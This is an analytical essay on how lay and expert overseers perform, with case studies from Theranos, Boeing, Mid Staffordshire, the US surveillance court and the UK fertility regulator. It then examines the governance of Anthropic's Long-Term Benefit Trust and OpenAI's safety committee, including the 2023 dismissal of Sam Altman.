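A national commission on regulating AI in healthcare received these findings before publication, and in October the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to the UK government's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The public may have strengthened the case for ideas that the commission would have adopted anyway. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) describes a meeting with eight companies on 2 February, before the public workshops began. The companies had already asked for risk-based rules and better monitoring of tools in use.

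The commission's separate discussions with health professionals show that experts can identify how a sensible safeguard chosen by lay participants might fail. The professionals agreed that AI should support clinicians and not replace them, but warned that clinicians under time pressure may trust it too much, and that relying on it could erode their skills. Both would weaken the human oversight that the public saw as an important safeguard.

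### Who chooses the question and the experts

Critics of citizen panels object that the organisers can steer the result without lying. The organisers decide what to ask, which options to offer and which experts to invite, and members new to a subject may not notice what is missing.

The Swiss panel shows why this worry is reasonable. EPFL helped pay for the panel, hosted it and provided the main expert, whose talk covered Swiss AI projects. The members then called for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. They might well have done so anyway, since universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the survey beforehand. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject are poorly placed to judge whether a briefing on it was balanced.

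Organisers can reduce the influence of their framing by giving up some control. The Danish panels wrote their own questions and helped to choose the experts. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing for the poll on AI agents, although the choice of topic still suited the companies involved. A more demanding test would be to give two randomly chosen panels different briefings, written by rival groups. If the panels reached similar conclusions, the framing probably mattered little.

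### Following up

Most panels disband when they finish their report, so their members can't check whether anyone keeps the promises made in response, or revise their advice when the facts change. This is a serious weakness for panels on AI, where a recommendation can go out of date within months.

Cambridge created a permanent Biohazards Committee to oversee the research. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three members of the original board advising the new committee on how to monitor the research. This let the city keep some of what the board had learned without asking its members to serve indefinitely.

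Other places hold repeated panels. Brussels planned to bring together about 65 residents in autumn 2026 for its fourth citizens' climate assembly, this time on digital technology (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a proposal for a permanent British assembly on AI. A permanent assembly could revisit its earlier recommendations, but if its members stayed for years, they might be captured, as members of any other committee might. Replacing some of them each year would be a reasonable compromise.

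### Advice without power

A government can easily ignore a panel that only advises, or quote only the recommendations it likes. One remedy is for the government to promise, before the panel meets, to respond publicly to every recommendation. It could still reject a recommendation, but it would have to explain why.

Oregon's panels advise voters directly instead of the government, and voters can also ignore them. The panel on Measure 73 opposed it 21 to 3, but voters passed it. That is a fair outcome in a democracy, since nobody elected the panel. Binding power would make panels harder to ignore but also give companies and campaigners more reason to influence the members and the briefing. Standing boards with formal power over AI companies face similar pressures.

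A panel might still affect powerful organisations if they all trust it. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that AI companies and governments would be better off slowing down together, but that each fears the others will race ahead. Outside evaluators could report whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace, but its rivals have little reason to trust the results if the companies hire the evaluators and set the safety thresholds themselves. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that is independent of companies and governments.

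Such an assembly could not inspect an AI system itself, so the companies and governments would still need evaluators they all trusted.

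## Case studies of non-expert overseers

When oversight fails badly enough, courts and public inquiries can make people hand over minutes and testify about what they knew. Their records contain details that profit figures and surveys do not, such as which warnings reached the overseers and what the overseers asked about them. In several well-known failures, someone lower in the organization already knew about the problem, and the overseers either never heard of it or heard something and did not ask about it.

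### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded the Californian company Theranos in 2003 and promised to run many tests on a single drop of blood for a fraction of the usual price, but the company ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. It eventually had to correct tens of thousands of patients' results, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

Theranos's board was famous for its statesmen. George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, agreed to meet the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, for ten minutes and stayed for two and a half hours. According to Fortune (2014), Shultz was struck by Holmes's "purity of motivation", joined the board that month, and within three years had introduced nearly all the other outside directors to the company. They included Henry Kissinger as well as a former defence secretary, two former senators and the retired admiral Gary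 Roughead. *Theranos' board* (Reingold, 2015) criticised the directors' lack of relevant expertise.

Only two of the directors were physicians (Fortune, 2015): the former senator Bill Frist, who had been a heart-transplant surgeon, and William Foege, who had led the US Centers for Disease Control. Neither was a laboratory specialist. Surgeons often order blood tests, but checking whether a new machine measures potassium correctly takes different expertise.

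In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed how much Theranos relied on other companies' machines. Two directors, Shultz and Roughead, later testified in an investor's lawsuit about why they had not found this out themselves. Bloomberg (2017) quotes Shultz, who had assumed that the company was using its own technology: "I didn't probe into it. It didn't occur to me." Roughead knew that Theranos sometimes used other machines but learned how often only from the press. Even then, he did not ask Holmes directly whether Theranos's own system worked. The company said that the published extracts of the testimony were misleading. MedCity News concluded from the same testimony that the directors weren't equipped to understand the science and that managers had not tried to teach them.

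The laboratory staff knew much more. Erika Cheung, who worked there, wrote to federal regulators about inaccurate results and testified that executives often told staff to hide things, even from visitors who came for demonstrations. Shultz's grandson Tyler, who also worked at Theranos, has said he warned his grandfather, who believed Holmes. James Mattis, a general who sat on the board, told the jury at Holmes's trial that he eventually "didn't know what to believe about Theranos anymore", according to Dark Daily.

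A laboratory specialist on the Theranos board would probably have made a difference. The obvious request was to compare results from the same blood samples on a Theranos machine and a standard one, and a specialist would have recognised an excuse for not doing so. But Roughead already knew enough to ask which machines ran which tests, and any director could have talked to laboratory staff without Holmes present.

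Expertise might not have been enough either. The pharmacy chain Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant before it offered Theranos blood tests in its stores. The consultant became suspicious, but Walgreens executives went ahead anyway. The founder of Theranos also had enough votes to replace any director who objected.

### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty to monitor, often called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board, and must not consciously ignore what they learn from it. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court applied this duty to Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because shareholders had plausibly alleged that its board had no system for overseeing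 food safety. A director who knows nothing about bacteria can meet this duty because it requires effort and honesty, not technical skill.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor on each plane caused the flight-control software to push the nose down. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee safety, and in September 2021 a Delaware judge let the main claim proceed.

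The shareholders, drawing on the company's own board papers, alleged that the board lacked channels for receiving safety information. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the full board did not regularly discuss it, and no rule required managers to bring safety problems to the directors. After the first crash, the board waited more than three weeks to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors postponed their own investigation until the regulators had finished theirs, and the second crash came the following month. At this stage of a lawsuit the judge has to accept the shareholders' well-supported allegations, and the two sides settled before the allegations could be tested at trial.

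Boeing's chief executive, who also chaired the board, was an aerospace engineer. One outside director had run a business that made aircraft engines, and another had run an airline. All three could have understood a report that an important system depended on a single sensor, but nothing ensured that they would get one. A lack of expertise was therefore not the main cause of these failures. A lay director could have asked what safety problems pilots and engineers had reported since the last meeting.

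The settlement gave Boeing's board both expertise and information. Boeing had to keep at least three directors with experience of aviation, engineering or product safety, and to add one within a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*. It also had to have an independent chair and appoint an ombudsman for staff with safety concerns. According to *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), the board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and a separate Aerospace Safety Committee, made up entirely of independent directors with relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024.

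In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The fuselage had arrived from a supplier with defective rivets, and workers had removed four bolts and opened the panel to repair the rivets. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing such panels. The workers did not put the bolts back, and nobody inspected the work or recorded that the bolts had been removed.

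Managers had told the directors about almost every factor in this accident: the supplier's defects, repairs on the production line, poor record-keeping and the loss of experienced workers in the pandemic. But their reports mostly described trends and improvement plans across a company of about 150,000 people. Somebody would have had to notice that these four weaknesses could combine in a single repair, and an expert on the board is only somewhat more likely to do that than a careful lay member.

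In December 2023, managers told the safety committee that staff had made fewer reports through the company's system for raising concerns than in the previous year. This figure may have received less scrutiny than it deserved. The fall could have meant fewer problems or more fear of reporting them, and a lay director could have asked how managers knew that it was good news. Two months later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expert panel, a group of outside specialists that Congress had ordered after the crashes, made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It described a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers on safety. Employees who checked the aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation (Koenig, 2024).

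Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn, who had also judged the first case, dismissed the claim. Delaware law distinguishes sharply between a flawed effort to oversee a company and a conscious refusal to oversee it, and the directors had seen nothing that amounted to a warning they ignored in bad faith. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, a commentary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, interprets the ruling as taking a narrower view of directors' liability than other recent cases.

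Together, the two rulings give directors a strong reason to set up a reporting system but a much weaker one to find out whether it works. They don't show that the new board oversaw safety well, because that was not the legal question. They also don't show that the reforms failed, since nobody knows what would have happened at Boeing without them.

### Mid Staffordshire

Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands went without food, water, pain relief and help to reach the toilet. Receptionists without medical training decided which emergency patients were urgent. The barrister Robert Francis led two inquiries. The first, the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Inquiry, reported in 2010. The second, the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), also examined the regulators and other bodies that had missed the problem.

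Francis first blamed the board for failing to listen to patients, correct deficiencies or tackle a culture that tolerated poor care, according to the summary in *The Francis report* by HFMA, an association of health service finance staff. The directors concentrated on waiting-time targets and the budget. In 2006 the hospital set out to save about £10 million, which meant cutting some 150 posts, and the board did not properly examine how this would affect nursing.

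The board included two clinicians, a medical director and a chief nurse, as English hospital boards must. But the non-executive directors, who oversaw the managers from outside, tended to treat care on the wards as an operational matter for the staff, and the senior doctors had largely withdrawn from management. So the lay directors deferred to clinicians who were not watching over the quality of care, and were further reassured by favourable ratings from outside bodies.

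They did receive one technical warning. In 2007 a company that analyses hospital data published standardised death rates, which compare the number of patients who died with the number expected from their ages and illnesses. A hospital with exactly the expected number scores 100. This one scored 127, meaning that 27% more patients died than expected. The hospital's managers responded mainly by checking whether clerks had recorded patients' illnesses wrongly, which would have made the expected number too low.

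It was reasonable to suspect that the records were wrong, and statisticians disagreed about how far to trust these death rates. A statistician on the board could have explained the dispute but not settled it from the boardroom. The directors needed someone to check the care of the patients who had died while others checked the coding. A lay member could have asked for that without taking a side on the statistics.

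The relatives of patients, most of them lay people, saw the problem before the board did. They knew that a confused patient could not reach a glass of water, and many of them complained. The hospital compiled quarterly reports on complaints throughout these years. Julie Bailey, whose mother had died there in 2007, set up a campaign group that helped bring the problem to national attention. The official patients' forum, also made up mainly of lay people, achieved little by comparison. Francis found that such local bodies were ineffective, so being a patients' representative did not guarantee that someone would notice what patients were going through.

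### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether American spy agencies may carry out certain kinds of surveillance. Its judges come from ordinary federal courts and serve part-time. They usually hear only from the government, in secret, so no opponent points out weaknesses in the evidence.

In May 2006 the court let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect the phone records of enormous numbers of Americans. The records covered who had called whom and when, but not what they had said. Because almost none of these people were under suspicion, the court allowed analysts to search the records only for phone numbers that they had specific grounds to link to terrorism.

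For almost three years, the NSA broke this condition every day. It kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its analysts and automatically compared them with the incoming records. The agency told the court that every number on the list had met the standard, except for some American numbers that had a court-approved basis or had been in direct contact with a number that met it. But the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) reports that in January 2009 the agency had approved only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list.

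Part of the explanation was confusion. An NSA lawyer had drafted the description in 2006 and asked colleagues to check its accuracy, but nobody corrected it. Reviewers understood its technical terms differently, and the agency later admitted that no single person fully understood how the system worked. It also argued that some staff had thought the rule covered only "archived" data. The court said this "strains credulity", since on that reading the agency could have avoided the rule by searching the records before archiving them.

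At a hearing in August 2006, one of the judges asked the NSA's witness to affirm that the agency's report was accurate. It was a sensible question for a generalist to ask, but an honest witness can still be wrong when nobody in the organisation understands the whole system.

Would a technical expert have done better? Perhaps, by asking the NSA to trace a single phone number through the system from the moment its records arrived. But there was also a check that required no technical knowledge. Suppose the judge had picked three numbers from the list at random and asked to see the approval for each. If the proportion was the same as in 2009, the chance that all three had approval was

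(1,935 / 17,835)³ ≈ 0.0013,

or about one in 800. The judge would almost certainly have uncovered the problem that afternoon.

After the judges learned of the mistakes, the U.S. government (2009) asked them to leave the programme unchanged and said that it was already fixing the problems. The court refused to rely on that assurance. It required the NSA to get approval for each number it wanted to search, except in emergencies. It also demanded evidence that the programme was worth having, since the government could point to only three preliminary investigations that had resulted from it. That September, even after a full review of its systems, the NSA reported more mishandling of data (Homan and Kincaid, 2014).

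In 2011 the court discovered that the government had also misdescribed how it collected internet messages. Judge John Bates complained that this was the third such misrepresentation about a major programme in less than three years. This time the NSA examined a random sample of about 50,000 items, and Bates used the results to estimate that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He ruled part of the programme unlawful. Judges with no engineering background could therefore reach a sound conclusion about a complicated system once somebody had measured what it collected.

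In 2015, after leaks had revealed the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, Congress required the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to keep a list of at least five outside advisers on privacy, intelligence or communications technology, all with access to classified information. The judges would normally appoint one when a case raised a new or important legal question, and could also appoint one for technical advice in other cases. Most of those on the list have been lawyers.

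In 2018 these advisers argued that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to keep proper records of its searches for Americans in one set of intercepted messages, and the court agreed. But they can help only in cases where they are brought in. The FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, looked routine, and the judges appointed no outside adviser for them. The justice department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications.

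### The fertility regulator

Parliament put lay people in charge of Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, the chair and deputy chair must never have been doctors, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or helped decide whether to commission or fund research that uses them. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must come from these groups, including at least one doctor and one person who has worked with eggs, sperm or embryos.

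If the authority has a chair, a deputy and twelve other members, four or five of the twelve must be from the professional groups, and at least nine of the fourteen must be from outside them. The rule is meant mainly to limit the influence of professional interests. A geneticist who has never worked on embryos could therefore count towards the outside majority. An official who once funded embryo research could not chair the authority, even if that official knew little science. The authority's chairs have included a lawyer and a historian.

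The authority gets scientific advice from a standing committee on scientific and clinical advances, which includes outside specialists. For its hardest decision, on mitochondrial donation, it also used separate expert panels. Some women have faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and can pass serious diseases on to their children. Doctors wanted to prevent this by combining the parents' genetic material with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg.

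Between 2011 and 2016 the expert panels reviewed the evidence four times and asked for further experiments. The authority separately consulted the public on whether the technique was acceptable. Parliament legalised the technique in 2015. In December 2016, after the last review, the authority decided to allow it only for patients at high risk who had no suitable alternative, with approval for each patient. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births, with faulty mitochondria undetectable or at low levels.

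Eight births are too few to prove that the technique is safe in the long term. The case is still a good example of dividing the work between specialists, who judged whether the experiments supported the safety claims, and a mostly lay body, which decided which patients could reasonably take the remaining risk.

The authority did worse at making sure clinics got their paperwork right, which looks like a much easier task. Since 2009, the unmarried partner of a woman who conceives with donor sperm at a clinic has become the child's legal parent only if both partners sign the correct forms before treatment. After a court case exposed mistakes at one clinic, the authority told all clinics to check their files. Fifty-one of them, nearly half, found missing or incorrect forms. Some parents had to go to court to be recognised as their children's legal parents. In 2015 Sir James Munby, then the head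 of England's family courts, questioned whether the authority's regulation, or at least its powers, had been adequate.

Finding these mistakes did not require an understanding of embryology. A lay majority may make an authority more interested in consent, but someone still has to check the files for errors.

### What went wrong in each case

Few, if any, of the failures by lay overseers in these cases resulted mainly from a lack of knowledge.

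| Case | Expertise among the overseers | Who had the missing information | Main cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Two physicians, no laboratory specialist | Laboratory staff | Missing knowledge, made worse by deference to Holmes |
| Boeing before the crashes | Some aviation and engineering experience | Engineers and managers | No reliable channel to the board |
| Boeing in 2024 | A safety committee of specialists | Workers on the production line | Reports too general to reveal the fault |
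| Mid Staffordshire | A doctor and a nurse, both executives | Patients, relatives and ward staff | Deference to clinicians and outside ratings |
| Surveillance court | None | Various NSA staff, none with the full picture | False reports that nobody checked |
| Fertility regulator, consent forms | A large minority of specialists | Clinics, in their own files | Too little checking |

The categories overlap. Theranos directors who understood laboratories might have deferred to Holmes less, and better reporting at Stafford would have made it harder to leave everything to the doctors. Expertise would have helped most at Theranos, where the central question was whether a machine worked, and least with the consent forms.

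Cases like these are a seriously skewed sample, because governments set up inquiries when patients die, but nobody investigates a lay director whose awkward question stopped a bad product. Suppose an inquiry finds that nine out of ten boards that presided over a disaster had never spoken to junior staff alone. That means little if the same is true of nine out of ten boards without a disaster. To find out whether speaking to junior staff makes a difference, researchers would have to pick boards before they knew the outcome, then compare how the successful and unsuccessful ones had behaved.

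Hindsight also makes the missed question look easier than it was. Anyone who knows about the four bolts can pick out the record-keeping reports from the piles of paper Boeing's directors received. The directors had to read those reports alongside others about loose debris, lost tools and faulty altimeters, any of which might have caused the next accident. It is equally unfair to judge the surveillance judges by the three phone numbers, because they did not know that the alert list was the part of the system to check. A fairer criticism is that the judges had no routine for checking anything at random.

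Sworn testimony has its own bias, because directors who face a lawsuit, or might face one, are better off if they did not know about a problem than if they knew and did nothing. Shultz's and Roughead's accounts are believable partly because they are embarrassing, but both men still had something to lose.

### Lending expertise to lay deciders

Lay overseers can get technical help in several ways, but who appoints an adviser, and with what authority, matters more than whether there is one. After the press reports in 2015, Theranos moved several directors, including Shultz and Kissinger, to an advisory board and created a four-person medical board. But the medical board could only advise, and it had been set up by the company whose claims were in doubt. The remaining directors announced that they stood "wholeheartedly behind" the management. An adviser whom the overseers chose and paid for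 separately would have had less reason to soften any criticism.

It also matters who decides when to ask for advice. The surveillance court's advisers depend on a judge to notice that a case is unusual, which is hard without their expertise. The fertility regulator's committee meets regularly and looks for new developments, so it can raise a problem that the lay members have never heard of. A body that can afford only occasional advice could at least let its advisers see the list of upcoming decisions and choose some to examine.

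A technical panel works best with a narrow question. If lay members ask their experts "Should we allow this?", the experts have to decide which risks are acceptable, and the lay members may just accept the answer. Lay members do better to ask how large the risk is, how sure the experts are and what further test would change the experts' minds. The mitochondrial panels could say which experiments were still missing and let the authority decide whether to wait for them.

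The right to question staff is probably the cheapest of these arrangements, and it would have been useful at Theranos, Boeing and Stafford. It works only if staff can speak without their managers listening. Boeing's ombudsman was supposed to be neutral, but under the settlement reported to the company's chief aerospace safety officer, which would have made it awkward to bring a complaint about that officer's department to the board. Directors can also see the work for themselves. On 18 January 2024, thirteen days after the panel blew off, members of Boeing's safety committee inspected the factory that had made the damaged aircraft. Regular visits, on days the factory did not choose, would let both lay and expert directors compare the reports with the work.

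## The boards that oversee AI companies

An AI safety board is a board, board committee or trust with formal power over an AI company's safety decisions or over the choice of its directors. Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable AI models, each have one. Anthropic's is a trust that elects most of the company's directors, and none of the trustees comes from AI research. But an AI researcher chairs OpenAI's safety committee, and a second joined it in September 2026.

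### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a kind of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. These directors may put safety ahead of profit, but normally only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. In 2023 Anthropic therefore issued a special class of shares to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The shares let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors, and that number was to grow to a majority within four years.

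The trust now has one empty seat and four trustees, all of them lay members where AI is concerned. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in July 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

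Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public in November, says the trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but the current trustees cover only the last three. One of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano, was a well-known AI safety researcher, but he left in 2024 and is now the newest member of OpenAI's committee.

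Stubbs comes closest to filling the gap. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, uses AI tools in his research every day, and has written about whether AI-assisted results can be reproduced. In the Delaware DNA experiment, general scientific education helped jurors more than any aid did. So Stubbs, as a physicist, may well notice when a safety test has too few trials to support its conclusion, but he is less likely to know whether it was the right test to run.

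The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A fair reply is that the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and they could appoint an AI researcher to the board without being researchers themselves. So far they have not. Their appointees have been Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Jay Kreps, who co-founded a data software company; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis.

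Anthropic pays the trustees only for their time, and they own none of its shares, but they can still have something to gain from the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, a post described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Appoints Former California Supreme Court Justice as First Global Affairs Chief* (2026). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his conduct as a trustee, but a waiting period before former trustees can work for the company would remove the doubt. Stubbs has a weaker tie to the company. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had helped Harvard get access to several companies' AI models, including Anthropic's.

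The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). New Zealand's ethics committees limit lay members to six years because of the risk of capture, and Anthropic's trustees face the same risk. But a trustee who starts with no knowledge of AI may need several years to learn enough to question the company's researchers.

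### What the trustees control

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, though one of the four needs further approval. It also advises the company's leaders and gets advance notice of certain actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

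The trustees do not normally decide whether Anthropic releases a model. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes one exception. Both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risks other developers already create. This is demanding for four lay people, because they would need some idea of what rival models can do.

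The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither is an AI researcher. Anthropic says that Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he has seen how a heavily regulated industry tests a product before selling it. But the directors who know most about AI are the company's executives, whom the rest of the board is supposed to oversee.

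The trust's majority was also short-lived at first. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave it four of the seven directors, but Kreps resigned in May and his seat was still empty on 7 October, although finding a replacement required no understanding of AI. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive normally had the deciding vote in a tie, so for at least four months the trust's appointees could not have outvoted the others.

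### Who can overrule the trustees

From the start, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who designed it explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required majority would rise as the company gained experience with the arrangement and its technology became more powerful. Critics worried that the trust might therefore have little power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticizes the company for not publishing the details, including the size of the required majority.

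The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried thinks this override makes the trust workable. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he predicts that trustees who know investors can remove them will push the company in a certain direction but back off before going too far. That would make the trust easier for investors to accept, but weakest in an emergency, when stopping a dangerous model might cost investors the most.

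The sale of shares in November changed who holds power. Anthropic's seven founders now hold a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which normally decides the election of the other three directors. Employees got shares that carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, the people best placed to override the trustees include the managers the trust is supposed to keep in check. The founders' power is not permanent, though, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough of them have left.

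Outside shareholders cannot easily make the trustees follow their own rules. Sharma reports that to sue, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year beforehand and throughout the lawsuit. Amazon and Google own about 28% of the company in shares that carry no general vote, so 10% of the voting shares is about 7% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the sale, that is roughly $100 billion of stock. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but members of the public, whom the trust exists to protect, cannot.

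Secrecy is now less of a problem. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque because Anthropic had not disclosed its terms. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with the US financial regulator.

Sharma suggests another test of a company's safety promises: asking what a 90-day launch delay would cost. According to Zinner, Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year from 30 September 2026. If these are spread evenly, about $17 billion would fall due in 90 days. The company kept about $117 billion from the share sale and would still earn money from its existing models. It can therefore afford to wait, and the pressure to release would come more from rivals and impatient customers than from the need to pay its bills.

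The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) reports that supporters of the trust think trustees with no financial stake are better than none, and that a member as well known as Bernanke makes the trustees harder to ignore. That is probably true, but only if the public finds out when the company ignores them. Trustees who disagree with a release could publish their reasons, and the company's annual public benefit report already includes a commentary from the trustees.

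### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has more direct power. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) says the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major models. It also receives reports on models already in use and meets members of the safety and security teams. One of its first tasks was to review the tests of the o1 model.

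The committee had four members when it became independent of management in 2024. Zico Kolter, the chair, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. Christiano joined them in September 2026.

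Christiano knows the subject and the company unusually well. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and helped to develop one of the main methods for training them. This should make it hard for managers to mislead him about a safety test, though he may also have friends among the people he oversees. His appointment also limits his work as an adviser to the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will now stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

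| Body | Members' backgrounds | AI researchers | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Global health, national security, economics, astrophysics | None | Must approve some risk reports, and elects most directors |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Medicine and drug development, government and business | None | Helps to oversee model safety |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | AI research, law, the military, business | Two | Can delay a release |

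The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that controls the company and appoints its directors. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, after negotiating conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under those conditions, the committee can stop a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The expert directors who may have taken risks on shareholders' behalf at American banks had no such duty.

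Fried doubts that the restructuring solved much. He says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, picked the current board, and that nearly all the charity's directors also sit on the company's board. Directors who serve on both may find it hard to set revenue aside when considering safety. Kolter and Christiano do not have this problem because they attend the company's board only as observers.

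Outsiders cannot easily tell how the committee has used its power. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that it could ask for a release to be delayed, but would not say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential. A committee that never delays anything may be weak, or managers may fix problems early because they expect it to object. In the boardroom experiment that Harris and Raviv describe, the threat of a veto was enough to stop most bad projects. Publishing the number of delays each year, without naming the models, would give outsiders some evidence of how the committee uses its power and would reveal few secrets.

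### What OpenAI's directors knew in November 2023

OpenAI's earlier board had a lot of formal power and some of the world's best AI expertise, but its outside directors struggled to find out what the company was doing. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company and held three of the board's six seats. The outside directors were D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and AI policy researcher Helen Toner. On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board.

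Toner said in a podcast interview the following year that the outsiders had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In fairness to Altman, ChatGPT was a new way to use a kind of model that OpenAI already sold, and few people expected it to become so popular. But Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were on the board and presumably knew about the launch. Having experts on a board does little to help the other members if the experts don't share what they know.

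The journalist Keach Hagey describes two more incidents in *The Optimist* (2025). Altman told the board that a joint safety panel of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, then the company's newest model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. On another occasion, an employee happened to mention to another director that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Altman had not brought this up in the board meeting that had just ended. Neither discovery required knowing how GPT-4 worked.

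The directors were less careful when they dismissed Altman. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, and that much of its evidence came from one executive, Mira Murati. He had not checked some of the claims with the other people involved. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so the public cannot check its reasoning.

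Toner's account and the review are more compatible than they seem. Directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them. They can also have good reason to dismiss the chief executive and still handle the dismissal badly. In 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former directors repeated in court that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled against Musk in May, but the verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right about Altman.

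The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not sustain the decision. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

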